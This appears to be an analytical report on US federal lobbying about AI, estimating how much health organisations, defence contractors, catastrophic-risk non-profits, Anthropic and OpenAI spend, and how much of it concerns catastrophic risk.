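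Hospitals have asked for lighter rules on clinical software, along with some safeguards. When the Department of Health and Human Services asked how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, the American Hospital Association urged it to build on existing AI policies, remove barriers to developing and deploying AI tools, and align payment incentives. The association also asked for policies to ensure that the tools are safe and effective, according to *AHA comments on AI in clinical care*, a summary by AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders. In October 2026 the hospital association sent the Food and Drug Administration recommendations on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, according to its page *Advocacy & Public Policy*.

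Lobbying on health records is harder to classify. Clinical AI needs patient data, so rules on who may see, share and sell records affect what companies can build. But lobbyists were working on those rules long before hospitals used language models. The American Medical Association had one entry for "Data privacy, cybersecurity, and AI" and another for proposed changes to the main federal rule on medical privacy. AHIP listed "artificial intelligence and privacy" and a bill on giving people access to their own health information. The hospital association listed the exchange of health data between computer systems without mentioning AI.

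Epic Systems, whose patient record software many hospitals use, reports very little lobbying. Congress.wiki shows about $80,000 across four reports, all through the firm McDermott+, on privacy, security and rules for AI in health care. Epic also organised a national roundtable on AI with UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin, and published recommendations for lawmakers, according to Epic's *National Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare produces key recommendations for lawmakers*. Lobbyists mostly don't have to disclose such work, so the reported spending is a poor guide to how much Epic does to influence policy.

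Oracle, another seller of health-record systems, reported spending $2.32 million on lobbying in the fourth quarter of 2025 in a filing with the U.S. Senate. Its lobbyists worked on record systems for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Pentagon and the Indian Health Service, and on "use of Artificial Intelligence in healthcare". The same sum covers lobbying on AI export controls, electricity for data centres, cloud contracts and AI in schools. Oracle mentioned AI under at least nine issue codes, only one of them the health code. It may well have spent a lot on lobbying about AI that quarter, but there is no way to tell how much of that related to patients.

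### How much of a health report is about AI

As a rough check on these reports, the table shows how many entries mention AI for each of three organisations. Each bill or topic counts as one entry.

| Organisation and quarter | Entries that mention AI | An example | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Hospital Association, first quarter of 2026 | 2 of about 90 | "the use of AI in healthcare" | Medicare payments, drug discounts, visas for health workers |
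| American Medical Association, second quarter of 2026 | 14 of more than 250 | "AI oversight" | Doctors' pay, student loans, fentanyl |
| Medtronic, fourth quarter of 2025 | 3 of 30 | "artificial intelligence enabled medical devices" | Tariffs, corporate tax, sterilising equipment |

These shares show that an organisation can be counted as lobbying on AI even if only a small share of its entries mention it. They do not measure spending, because an entry can represent one phone call or half of a lobbyist's work for the quarter.

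Counting people doesn't solve the problem. Tanglis and O'Grady attributed 28 AI lobbyists to the American Hospital Association, but that number is the size of its lobbying team. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, which the U.S. Senate publishes, the association named 28 lobbyists under the health code, which contains both AI entries, and the same 28 under Medicare, the budget, tax and immigration. The report doesn't show which of them ever discussed AI with an official.

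Medtronic filled in the form more carefully. It named three people under the health and Medicare codes and one under consumer issues, and those codes contain all its entries on AI. The whole report lists only five in-house lobbyists, but Tanglis and O'Grady counted 30 AI lobbyists for Medtronic over 2025, so most of the 30 probably worked for outside firms.

The American Medical Association came closest to lobbying on AI policy in general. It listed "AI oversight", mental health chatbots, deepfakes of doctors and a draft bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". "AI oversight" could mean anything from hospital audits to federal licensing of the most advanced models, though in a doctors' report something like hospital audits seems much more likely. None of the AI entries in these reports mentions catastrophic risk, so all of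 them fall outside the strict count.

### Why the $503 million is not AI spending

OpenSecrets also reported that AI-active firms in health, finance, insurance and real estate spent $503 million on lobbying in 2025. Like OpenSecrets' $957 million estimate for 2023, this figure covers the firms' lobbying on every subject, not only AI.

The hospital association, for example, spent $5.72 million on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying reports. If the association had left AI out of its reports that year, none of its lobbying budget would have counted towards the $503 million, even if its lobbyists had held the same meetings.

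The total can also rise for reasons unconnected with AI. In the second quarter of 2025 the Federation of American Hospitals, which represents for-profit hospitals, almost doubled its lobbying spending. Axios (2025) attributed the health industry's heavy spending that spring to the Republican tax and spending bill, which threatened large changes to Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes) and the Affordable Care Act insurance markets. Drug companies were also opposing tariffs and a plan to cut drug prices.

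Those older subjects still dominated in 2026. The American Medical Association, the American Hospital Association and AHIP together reported spending $19.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Premium ACA Credits Top Health Lobbying Disclosures* (2026). Tax credits for health insurance and the tax-exempt status of hospitals were among the leading subjects for top spenders. The entire health sector spent about $750 million on federal lobbying in 2024, including $387 million from makers of drugs and other health products and $116 million from hospitals and health systems, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

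No one can say how much of the $503 million went to AI lobbying. Splitting each firm's spending evenly across its entries would give about $11 million if every firm resembled the hospital association, with about 2 percent of its entries on AI, and about $50 million if every firm resembled Medtronic, with 10 percent. These are guesses based on three organisations and an arbitrary rule, and the published figure combines health and finance. But they suggest that the $503 million could overstate AI lobbying by a factor of ten or more.

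OpenSecrets' 64 percent figure is more useful, as long as it is used to measure how widely the subject has spread. Many more health organisations now think AI is worth mentioning to Congress, but they did not necessarily spend 64 percent more on it, and they may have lobbied on the same software before under another name.

### Lockheed Martin: AI beside missiles and aircraft

Large defence contractors raise the same difficulty. Lockheed Martin spent $15.7 million on lobbying in 2025, according to OpenSecrets. That included $4.14 million in the third quarter and $3.91 million in the fourth, according to Quiver Quantitative, a data site for investors. In its recent lobbying on the annual defence spending bill, the company listed AI in the same entry as hypersonic missiles, munitions and the F-35 fighter.

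Other established contractors do something similar. OpenSecrets found that Huntington Ingalls, which builds warships, listed a product called "FORTIS AI" alongside submarines, destroyers and aircraft carriers. Boeing combined AI policy with drones and Coast Guard purchases. Honeywell tied AI funding to cybersecurity and quantum computing programmes for the Navy. AI is a component in each case, so a lobbyist seeking money for the ship or aircraft is also seeking money for the software inside it.

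Lockheed's wording also changes from one report to the next. Its report for the first quarter of 2026, in the U.S. Senate's database, doesn't mention AI. It covers missiles, helicopters, radars, electronic warfare, classified programmes and wildfire technology, as well as a bill on dialysis patients, presumably included because Lockheed provides health insurance to its employees.

A keyword count would include all of Lockheed's spending in a quarter when its report mentions AI and none in a quarter when it doesn't, and neither result is plausible. Lockheed has not stopped building AI into its products, and some of that work may well fall under "cyber", "technology" or "classified programs" in the 2026 report. On its *Political Disclosures* page, Lockheed describes its public policy work as limited to its business interests and gives six examples, which range from national defence to international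 trade and do not include AI.

### Companies whose whole business is AI

The newer defence companies have much smaller lobbying budgets, but a far larger share of their spending can be counted as AI lobbying. Shield AI spent $1.4 million in 2025, and Scale AI, whose customers include the Pentagon, spent $1.2 million. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, increased its spending from $550,000 in 2024 to $910,000 in 2025. It lobbied on defence spending bills and for the use of autonomous systems by the Navy and Air Force.

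Together the three companies spent about $3.5 million, less than a quarter of Lockheed's total. If, hypothetically, a tenth of Lockheed's lobbying spending went to AI, that would be about $1.6 million, roughly as much as Shield AI spent. Ranking these companies by total spending is therefore a misleading way to judge which lobbies most on military AI.

Tanglis and O'Grady found 259 lobbyists working on AI for 57 defence clients. That is between four and five per client, below the average of six for all AI clients. Scale AI had 44 lobbyists, and Anduril, which makes drones and unmanned fighter jets, had 35. Palantir, whose software the military and police use for data analysis and surveillance, had 16, and L3Harris, an established contractor, had six.

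Smaller companies use more specific language than the large contractors. Torch.ai lobbied for provisions on "machine learning architecture, and data fusion" in the annual defence policy bill. Rebellion Defense wanted support for AI tools for "making sense of the battlespace", and Accrete AI listed "AI and national security" under the bill that authorises intelligence programmes. These companies ask Congress and the agencies to buy, test or fund a particular kind of product, so there is little doubt about the purpose of their lobbying spending.

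Legis1 puts Scale AI's lobbying spending at $3.15 million over the latest four quarters, more than twice OpenSecrets' figure for 2025. The two periods may differ, and Legis1 may have counted outside firms' fees twice. OpenSecrets' figure is safer for comparing Scale AI with other companies in 2025.

A client's identity can be better evidence of what it lobbies on than the text of its reports. Shield AI reported $350,000 in lobbying for the second quarter of 2026, but its filing listed no bills or policy topics, according to Legis1. A keyword search would therefore count none of that money as AI lobbying. Because the company sells an AI pilot, counting nearly all of it would almost certainly be more accurate. The broad count of catastrophic-risk lobbying also infers the subject of lobbying from the client's identity.

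Even specialist groups do some lobbying that has little to do with algorithms. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade association for makers of drones and other robots, listed the defence policy bill for 2027 and a bill to create a national commission on robotics. It also listed bills on manufacturing, the supply of critical minerals, and magnets, which drone motors need.

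Truthout contrasts the $15.7 million Lockheed spent on lobbying with the $1.8 million spent by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on algorithmic bias and surveillance among other issues. Much of the difference comes from Lockheed's lobbying on missiles and aircraft. The Leadership Conference spent more than Shield AI or Scale AI, but its total covers many civil rights issues, so neither its total nor Lockheed's measures AI lobbying alone.

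### Contracts, payment and wording in large bills

Defence companies mostly want contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Scale AI a $500 million contract to help the military sift data and make decisions, five times the size of a deal from September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quotes Dan Tadross, who leads the company's public-sector business, calling it proof that the department "is eager to adopt this technology". A company competing for contracts of that size can easily justify spending $1.2 million a year on access to the people who write budgets and requirements, though the award doesn't show that lobbying won the contract.

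Medicare payment plays a similar role in health care. Once Medicare agrees to pay for a type of AI tool, every hospital that treats Medicare patients becomes a more promising customer. Oracle's lobbying involved both industries, because the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs use its health-record system, and its lobbyists worked on the adoption and funding of such systems.

Both industries also try to add wording to large bills that Congress is likely to pass. The most important for military AI is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. Separate appropriations bills provide the money. The 2026 act includes provisions on autonomous weapons policy, which directly affect companies such as Shield AI. A few words in such a bill can create a pilot programme or change what the Pentagon may buy, without a separate vote on AI.

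Medtronic lobbied on the same defence act, but about the repair of medical devices, investment abroad and BIOSECURE, a measure restricting federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies. BIOSECURE mostly concerns supply chains and competition with China, though its name could mislead anyone searching for lobbying on engineered pandemics.

These reports contain much less evidence of lobbying for relief from liability than of hospitals' request to remove regulatory barriers, although hospitals and doctors have an obvious interest in who pays when an AI tool harms a patient. The American Medical Association's four entries under the code for torts (civil claims for harm) include a bill against algorithmic price-fixing, but none that names medical AI. The association may have raised liability under "AI oversight" or "Digital health and the autonomous practice of medicine".

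Existing institutions can meet most of these requests. Medicare can change a payment rule, the Food and Drug Administration can adjust its review of devices, and the Pentagon can buy a different drone. A particular company or profession gains, often within a budget cycle or two, and can compare the gain with what it paid its lobbyists. A new safety regime for advanced AI would instead require developers to take steps such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or letting outsiders check the results. Its main benefit would be a lower chance of disaster for everyone, which would not show up as revenue for any hospital or drone maker.

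Some health lobbying does seek protection from harm. The doctors want a qualified clinician to review insurers' AI-informed refusals, some of which could lead to a patient's death. But this requirement would regulate only how insurers use software, whether that software is a simple scoring program or the most capable model in the world. None of the rules the doctors have asked for would stop a developer from training and releasing a model able to help someone make a biological weapon.

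## Groups that lobby on catastrophic risk, and what they spend

A few non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk lobby Congress for rules on the most capable AI systems, a subject that hospitals, insurers and drone makers hardly mention. These non-profits probably spent about $2.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. AHIP, the insurers' association, spent more than that in the second quarter of 2026.

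The $2.3 million is an estimate, and the true figure could be from about $1 million to $3.5 million. For some groups, the estimate extrapolates a full year's spending from a few months. The group that spends the most, Americans for Responsible Innovation, may not belong in the count.

### The first registrations and TIME's comparison

Three of the groups registered within six weeks of each other in 2023, a few months after AI researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. The Center for AI Policy's registration took effect on August 1, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's on September 11, and the American Security Fund's on September 12 (U.S. Senate, 2025).

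In the TIME article *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, Henshall (2024) reported that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. OpenSecrets counted them by searching lobbying reports for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023.

The full article, which the forum user Espiritdescali reposted, also lists groups that spent much less. The Information Technology Industry Council spent $2.7 million. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, spent $120,000, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000.

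Each of the four companies therefore spent more than 125 times as much as the Action Fund, but this ratio exaggerates the gap in lobbying on AI, because the companies' totals cover every subject they lobbied on. The Action Fund also registered only in September, so its $80,000 covered less than four months of lobbying. At that rate it would have spent about $260,000 in a full year, which lowers the ratio to roughly 40 to one before excluding the companies' lobbying on other subjects.

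Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, guessed in the same article that large technology companies would outspend civil society "by five to one, ten to one". Chaudhry counted universities and every other kind of non-profit as civil society, so the guess is of little use for estimating what the catastrophic-risk groups alone spend.

The Action Fund's expenses rose from about $139,000 in 2023 to $2.39 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that compiles non-profits' tax returns. The Fund's lobbying very likely grew too, though probably not seventeenfold, because it also works on state policy, and federal lobbying totals mostly exclude research and publicity. The estimate for 2025 below uses the 2023 rate of $260,000 a year, which may well be too low.

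### Groups whose reports name the risk

The Center for AI Policy described its lobbying more plainly than almost any other group. Its first lobbyist, Jakub Kraus, reported work on the AI Labeling Act, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. Filings for the same engagement also included the phrase about "mitigating catastrophic risks", the clearest early example in the strict count. The Center then moved to in-house lobbying and used the phrase in seven of its next eight reports, according to Legis1.

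The Center had three lobbyists in 2025: Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years; Katherine Forscey, who had advised Representative Anna Eshoo on technology; and Jason Green-Lowe. According to the Center, its staff had half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the congressional aides responsible for AI.

This cost $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, according to an earlier Legis1 summary, and $74,165 in the second, or about $152,000 for the half-year. Legis1's longer totals are less reliable. The earlier summary gives the Center's spending since late 2023 as $483,720 but lists reports worth $531,720 for Forscey alone, which can't be right if both figures cover the same reports. The estimate for 2025 therefore uses only the two quarterly sums and includes nothing for the Center after June. Another half-year at the same rate would add about $150,000.

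The AI Policy Network, which registered in April 2025, uses even stronger language, and its founding purpose means it almost certainly belongs in the broad count. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, Jeffrey Starr wrote that much of the network's focus is on reducing the risk of humanity losing control of advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

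Starr also signed the Network's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026, which is in the U.S. Senate's database. The report lists "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" under the issue codes for defence, trade and science. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

Even here, some of the wording is boilerplate. The trade section also includes the sentence about superintelligence, but six of the seven bills it lists concern export controls and the agency that enforces them, and the seventh concerns AI's effects on jobs. Export controls on chips might reduce catastrophic risk by slowing the spread of dangerous models, but many people support the controls simply to stay ahead of China.

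Other bills are closer to the Network's stated purpose. Under science, it listed the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and the VET AI Act, which deals with audits by outside parties. It also listed a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Under defence, it listed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would direct the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI systems.

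The budget section contains a request for money for research on AI alignment and AI control. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and control research is meant to prevent disaster when they don't. This is about as direct as lobbying on loss of control gets, but the section contains none of the phrases used for the strict count.

Six lobbyists appear in all four sections, and they come from both parties. They include the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart and two of his former aides. Carrie Adams worked for Nancy Pelosi when Pelosi was Speaker, and Ethan Saxon worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal.

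Legis1 puts the Network's lobbying spending in the first nine months of 2025 at $349,000, the sum of $264,000 of in-house expenses and $85,000 in fees for an outside firm, Skyline Capitol. The in-house figure should already include the fees, so $264,000 is the better total. The Network spent $124,000 of that in the third quarter, and another quarter at that level would bring the year's total to about $390,000.

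The strict count treats the Network differently in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the words about superintelligence appeared in Skyline Capitol's reports, while Legis1 describes the Network's own reports as covering preparedness for AGI, limits on the spread of advanced models, testing and liability. On that description, only Skyline's fees belong in the strict count for 2025. By early 2026 the Network's own report included the sentence about superintelligence, so everything the Network spent counts, and the total rises even if the lobbyists said the same things in both years.

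### Groups whose reports use general language

Americans for Responsible Innovation spends much more and describes its lobbying much more vaguely. It reported $230,000 in expenses for the third quarter of 2024 in a filing with the U.S. Senate (2024). The filing listed three issue codes, and the whole description under two of them was "Issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies." The third entry concerned AI funding in a spending bill.

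ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* shows that the group's first registration used the same words. The two lobbyists were Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, who had worked at the White House budget office. Given their experience, they presumably had particular proposals in mind, but the report lists none.

Later reports were more specific but did not mention catastrophe. Legis1 lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act (on intimate images published without consent), the 2025 tax and spending bill, and appropriations for AI. It places the group in "a middle lane" between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of existential risk.

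*Lobbying Registration* (2026), from Neil Hill Global Strategies, one of the group's outside firms, describes the group as a "Non-profit focused on public interest advocacy related to artificial intelligence", which doesn't help much in classifying it. On a narrow reading of the definition, that description would exclude the group. The broad count here includes it because the governance of advanced AI is a large part of its work, but readers who disagree can use the total without it.

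Its spending is even harder to work out. Legis1 puts the total since April 2024 at $2.81 million and lists fees of $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. If Legis1 added in-house expenses and outside fees together, as it did for the AI Policy Network, it counted that $980,000 in fees twice and the real total was $1.83 million.

The lower figure, $1.83 million, fits better with the one quarter in the Senate filing. Over the seven quarters from April 2024 to December 2025, it averages about $260,000 a quarter, close to the $230,000 in the filing, while $2.81 million averages about $400,000. Assuming the group spent $230,000 in each of the last three quarters of 2024, it spent about $1.1 million in 2025 if Legis1 double-counted and about $2.1 million if it did not.

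Legis1 also wrongly says that the group's newest lobbyists, Jonathan Hale and Narda Jones of Neil Hill Global Strategies, have no congressional experience. The firm's registration lists both as former counsel to Senator Maria Cantwell and to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Hale also ran the staff of another Senate committee. The site is useful for finding reports, but its figures need checking against filings where possible.

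The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had outside lobbyists who registered for "Advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues", according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*. This description is similarly broad and doesn't show whether the institute supports or opposes regulation.

According to Congress.wiki, the group paid the law firm Dentons about $450,000 through March 2026. ProPublica's record shows a registration followed by three quarterly reports. ProPublica's record of West Front's work for Microsoft ends in early 2024. If the Dentons record ends then too, Dentons began in mid-2023 and had filed 11 reports by March 2026. Its fees would then average about $41,000 a quarter, or $160,000 a year, though they could have varied from year to year.

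The Alliance for Secure AI Action registered in October 2025 and says it educates the public about advanced AI. Its fourth-quarter report, published by the U.S. Senate, mentions the "implications and advancements of regulatory policies" and names bills including the annual defence act, several on exports of AI chips, and the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors.

None of these bills is mainly about extinction or loss of control. The Alliance's three lobbyists were its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, and two others, Riki Parikh and Caleb Knapp. The Center for AI Policy spent about $75,000 a quarter on a team of the same size, and in-house lobbying below $16,000 a quarter would not have required registration. The Alliance therefore probably spent between $16,000 and $75,000 in its first quarter. The estimate uses $50,000, and any error in that figure is small compared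 with the uncertainty about Americans for Responsible Innovation.

The American Security Fund's reports show that a list of bills can reveal little. The Senate database describes the fund as a "Nonprofit advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity". In the third quarter of 2025, the fund paid one firm, Allegiance Strategies, $30,000. Tyler Deaton was the firm's only lobbyist on the account.

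Deaton's report opens with "security surrounding advanced research in artificial intelligence" and then names 23 measures. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act closely fits the Fund's purpose, while others deal with children's use of social media, deceptive election advertising and sexual deepfakes. About 20 of the 23 date from the Congress that ended in January 2025, so they had lapsed when Deaton listed them.

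In the second quarter of 2026, the Fund again paid $30,000, and most of the same dead bills were still listed (U.S. Senate, 2026). Deaton had added two newer bills, including one on terrorists' use of generative AI. Dead bills can't be lobbied for, so the list is at best a record of what the Fund has cared about since 2023. At $30,000 a quarter, the Fund's spending comes to $120,000 a year.

The Fund may have spent more than that. The U.S. Senate's database also has a report for the fourth quarter of 2025 from another lobbyist, Gracey Roskam, with nearly the same text but without the newest bills. Roskam may have worked for the Fund too, or may have copied the list.

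Legis1 also reports that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, lobbies on AI governance. It gives no figure for Palisade's spending, and the estimate includes nothing for the group.

ControlAI (2026) describes its mission as averting "the extinction risks posed by superintelligence", and by March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices. Yet it does not seem to file lobbying reports, possibly because its briefings do not count as lobbying contacts or its team falls below the registration thresholds. Its campaign is one of the most explicit about extinction, but it is not included in any of the three counts.

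### Adding up 2025

The table gives the estimate for each group and the part that belongs in the strict count. All sums cover federal lobbying only.

| Group | Basis of the estimate | Broad count, 2025 | Strict count, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Total since April 2024, less fees probably counted twice and the assumed spending for 2024 | $1,140,000 | None |
| AI Policy Network | $264,000 through September, with the fourth quarter assumed equal to the third | $390,000 | $85,000 |
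| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Rate of spending in late 2023 | $260,000 | None assumed |
| Future of Life Institute | Average of fees since 2023 | $160,000 | None |
| Center for AI Policy | First two quarters only | $152,000 | $152,000 |
| American Security Fund | $30,000 a quarter | $120,000 | None |
| Alliance for Secure AI Action | Fourth quarter only, by comparison with a team of the same size | $50,000 | None |
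| Total | | About $2.3 million | About $240,000 |

Legis1 or the Senate attributes only about $450,000 of the broad count to particular months of 2025. The rest depends on the assumptions in the table. Without Americans for Responsible Innovation, the broad count falls to about $1.1 million. If Legis1 did not count that group's outside fees twice, the broad count rises to about $3.3 million. The Action Fund could raise it further. Lobbying made up more than half of its small budget in 2023, and the same share of its 2024 budget would have been about $1.4 million.

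The strict count depends on fewer uncertain figures. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives Skyline Capitol's fees as $130,000 over four filings. If all four belong to 2025, the strict count is about $280,000 instead of $240,000. Adding the Action Fund, assuming its reports use similar language, would bring it to about $540,000.

The broad count is four to ten times the strict one, and most of the difference comes from how people fill in a form. The American Security Fund works on AI safety and biosecurity but adds nothing to the strict count, because Deaton's list of bills doesn't include the Fund's reasons for supporting or opposing them. The strict count is better read as a measure of how many groups are willing to mention catastrophic risk in writing.

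Shield AI and Scale AI together spent $2.6 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than all the catastrophic-risk groups combined. Meta spent $26.29 million, about 11 times the broad count for those groups, but its total covers lobbying on far more than AI.

### The share of AI lobbying that concerns catastrophic risk

Fees paid to outside firms are the best basis for comparison, because the almost $130 million that Bloomberg Government counted for 2025 should include these groups' fees. The Future of Life Institute paid about $160,000, the American Security Fund about $120,000, and the AI Policy Network up to $130,000 to Skyline Capitol. Americans for Responsible Innovation paid its firms $980,000 over seven quarters, which suggests about $560,000 in 2025.

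The total is about $970,000, or about 0.75 percent of the $130 million. Without Americans for Responsible Innovation, the share falls to 0.3 percent. If all of that group's fees fell in 2025, the share would be about 1.1 percent. Only Skyline's fees meet the strict test, and they make up at most 0.1 percent of the $130 million.

These shares are probably too low, because the $130 million includes fees for work on other subjects, while the firms hired by the catastrophic-risk groups lobby on little except AI. If only half of the $130 million paid for AI lobbying, the broad share would be about 1.5 percent.

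Using organisations' total lobbying spending gives a larger share, but it is a worse comparison. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). The broad count is about 2 percent of that sum, and the strict count is about 0.25 percent.

The $105 million leaves out hundreds of smaller companies, hospitals and utilities that lobby on AI, but it includes the 11 companies' lobbying on all issues, not just AI. The broad count is about a quarter of 1 percent of OpenSecrets' $957 million for 2023, which covers far more organisations.

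If a fifth of the 11 companies' spending went to AI, that was about $21 million, roughly nine times what the catastrophic-risk groups spent. That would be near the upper end of Chaudhry's 2024 guess. But the one-fifth share is invented, and the ratio would change in proportion to it.

Counting people avoids these problems and gives a share close to that of outside fees. The reports and registrations described above name 21 people who lobbied for these groups between 2024 and early 2026. Tanglis and O'Grady found 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, so 21 is about 0.6 percent of that number. The count leaves out the Action Fund's staff and the three older firms that work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, but doubling it would raise the share to only a little over 1 percent.

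There is less evidence for 2026. If each group still active kept spending at its latest quarterly rate, together they would have spent about $1.8 million in the first three quarters. The strict count would be about $370,000, all from the AI Policy Network, whose own report now mentions superintelligence. The real total may well be higher, because Americans for Responsible Innovation has added a lobbying firm.

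On the same assumption, the groups' outside fees were about $250,000 in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 0.5 percent of the $53 million that Oprysko reported for AI lobbying. The difference from the 2025 share is too small to mean much, because Bloomberg's figures for the two years do not form one series and the estimate assumes that the groups did not grow.

Spending by large technology companies barely changed between the first and second quarters. Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent $21.25 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. The catastrophic-risk groups spent an estimated $600,000 that quarter, a little under 3 percent of the five companies' total.

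The total is far larger if it includes companies that lobby on AI safety along with other issues. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and its issues included AI safety standards, according to Axios. Adding Anthropic alone would more than quadruple the groups' estimated total for the quarter.

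## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much of their lobbying concerns catastrophic risk

Anthropic and OpenAI build the kind of AI that the catastrophic-risk groups worry about, and the heads of both companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But neither Anthropic's lobbying reports for the first half of 2026 nor OpenAI's for the last quarter of 2025 mention extinction, loss of control or any other catastrophe. On that evidence, none of their lobbying belongs in the strict count, though some of it may concern catastrophic risk and be described in other terms.

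### What the two companies spend

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $210,000 | $260,000 |
| 2024 | $720,000 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $3.13 million | $2.99 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 are the sums of the quarterly figures on LegiList. Its 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* and must consist of outside firms' fees, because Anthropic registered its own lobbyists only in March 2024. The first-quarter figure comes from Anthropic's filing (Anthropic, 2026), and the second-quarter figures for both companies come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

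OpenAI's 2023 figure comes from *AI Lobby Expands*, an article based on OpenSecrets data, and its figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. The 2024 figure comes from a weaker source, the website PowerMap (2026), but it fits the other evidence. Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* summarises a tally by Issue One in which OpenAI spent just under $3 million in 2025, roughly 70 percent more than the year before, which implies about $1.76 million for 2024.

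OpenAI spent more than twice as much on lobbying as Anthropic in 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about two-thirds more than OpenAI, and Anthropic had already spent more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025.

Some published totals for Anthropic are too high. The Washington Examiner puts the company's spending through 2025 at just over $5.1 million, about $1 million more than the table does. Double-counted fees to outside firms probably explain most of the difference. Legis1 lists $1.02 million in such fees, of which about $210,000 dates from 2023, before Anthropic filed its own reports. Those reports should already include the other $810,000 or so. Legis1 also gives $3.92 million for in-house lobbying, which equals the sum of Anthropic's filings through September 2025 if both versions of its report for the second quarter of 2025 are counted. Anthropic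 had corrected the figure in that report from $910,000 to $920,000. Without the superseded version, the sum is $3.01 million.

For the third quarter of 2026, the available figures combine Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending with Nvidia's. POGO put the total at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, but that figure is probably inflated. A more plausible total is nearly $6 million, from 24 ore, which also reported that the quarter was a record for each company. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent more than their second-quarter total of $3.17 million. They probably spent no more than about $4.1 million, because a record for Nvidia would exceed the $1.9 million it spent in one quarter of 2025.

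### Anthropic's 25 issues

Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026, in the U.S. Senate's database, has seven sections and names seven lobbyists. It contains 25 different entries, many of which appear in several sections. The table sorts the entries by their wording and titles.

| Subject | Entries | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls, chips and distillation | 6 | Chip Security Act |
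| Defence, intelligence and procurement | 5 | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Safety standards and oversight | 3 | "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" |
| Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure | 2 | Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act |
| Children's safety | 2 | GUARD Act |
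| Energy | 1 | "Artificial Intelligence Energy Infrastructure" |
| Health care | 1 | "Artificial Intelligence in Health Care" |
| Federal research funding | 1 | The Energy Department's Genesis Mission |
| Copyright | 0 | |
| Antitrust | 0 | |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a competitor copy some of its abilities cheaply.

The three entries on safety standards and oversight are the most likely to concern catastrophic risk. One is in the table, and the others are "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" and the AI National Security Safeguards Act. The American Medical Association used almost the same words about oversight, probably with hospitals and insurers in mind. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and is more likely to mean rules for those models. Still, "standards" could refer to tests for dangerous abilities or to technical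 requirements for software that the government buys, and the report doesn't show what Anthropic wanted.

The three safety entries make up 12 percent of the 25, so an even split of the $1.97 million would assign them about $236,000. Dividing the money first among the seven sections and then among the entries in each would assign them only about $114,000, because health care and energy each have a section to themselves. Including the entries on export controls and cybersecurity raises the count from three to 11 and the even share to about $870,000.

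The figure is at most the full $1.97 million, and realistically less, because some of the lobbyists' time presumably went to the bills on jobs and children.

The first-quarter report had 16 different entries, of which only "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" clearly belongs under safety standards. Dividing the $1.56 million total evenly among the entries assigns about $98,000 to that one. Between the two quarters, the money assigned to safety more than doubled, though total spending rose by only 26 percent. Anthropic may have lobbied more on safety that spring, or it may just have written a longer and more detailed list.

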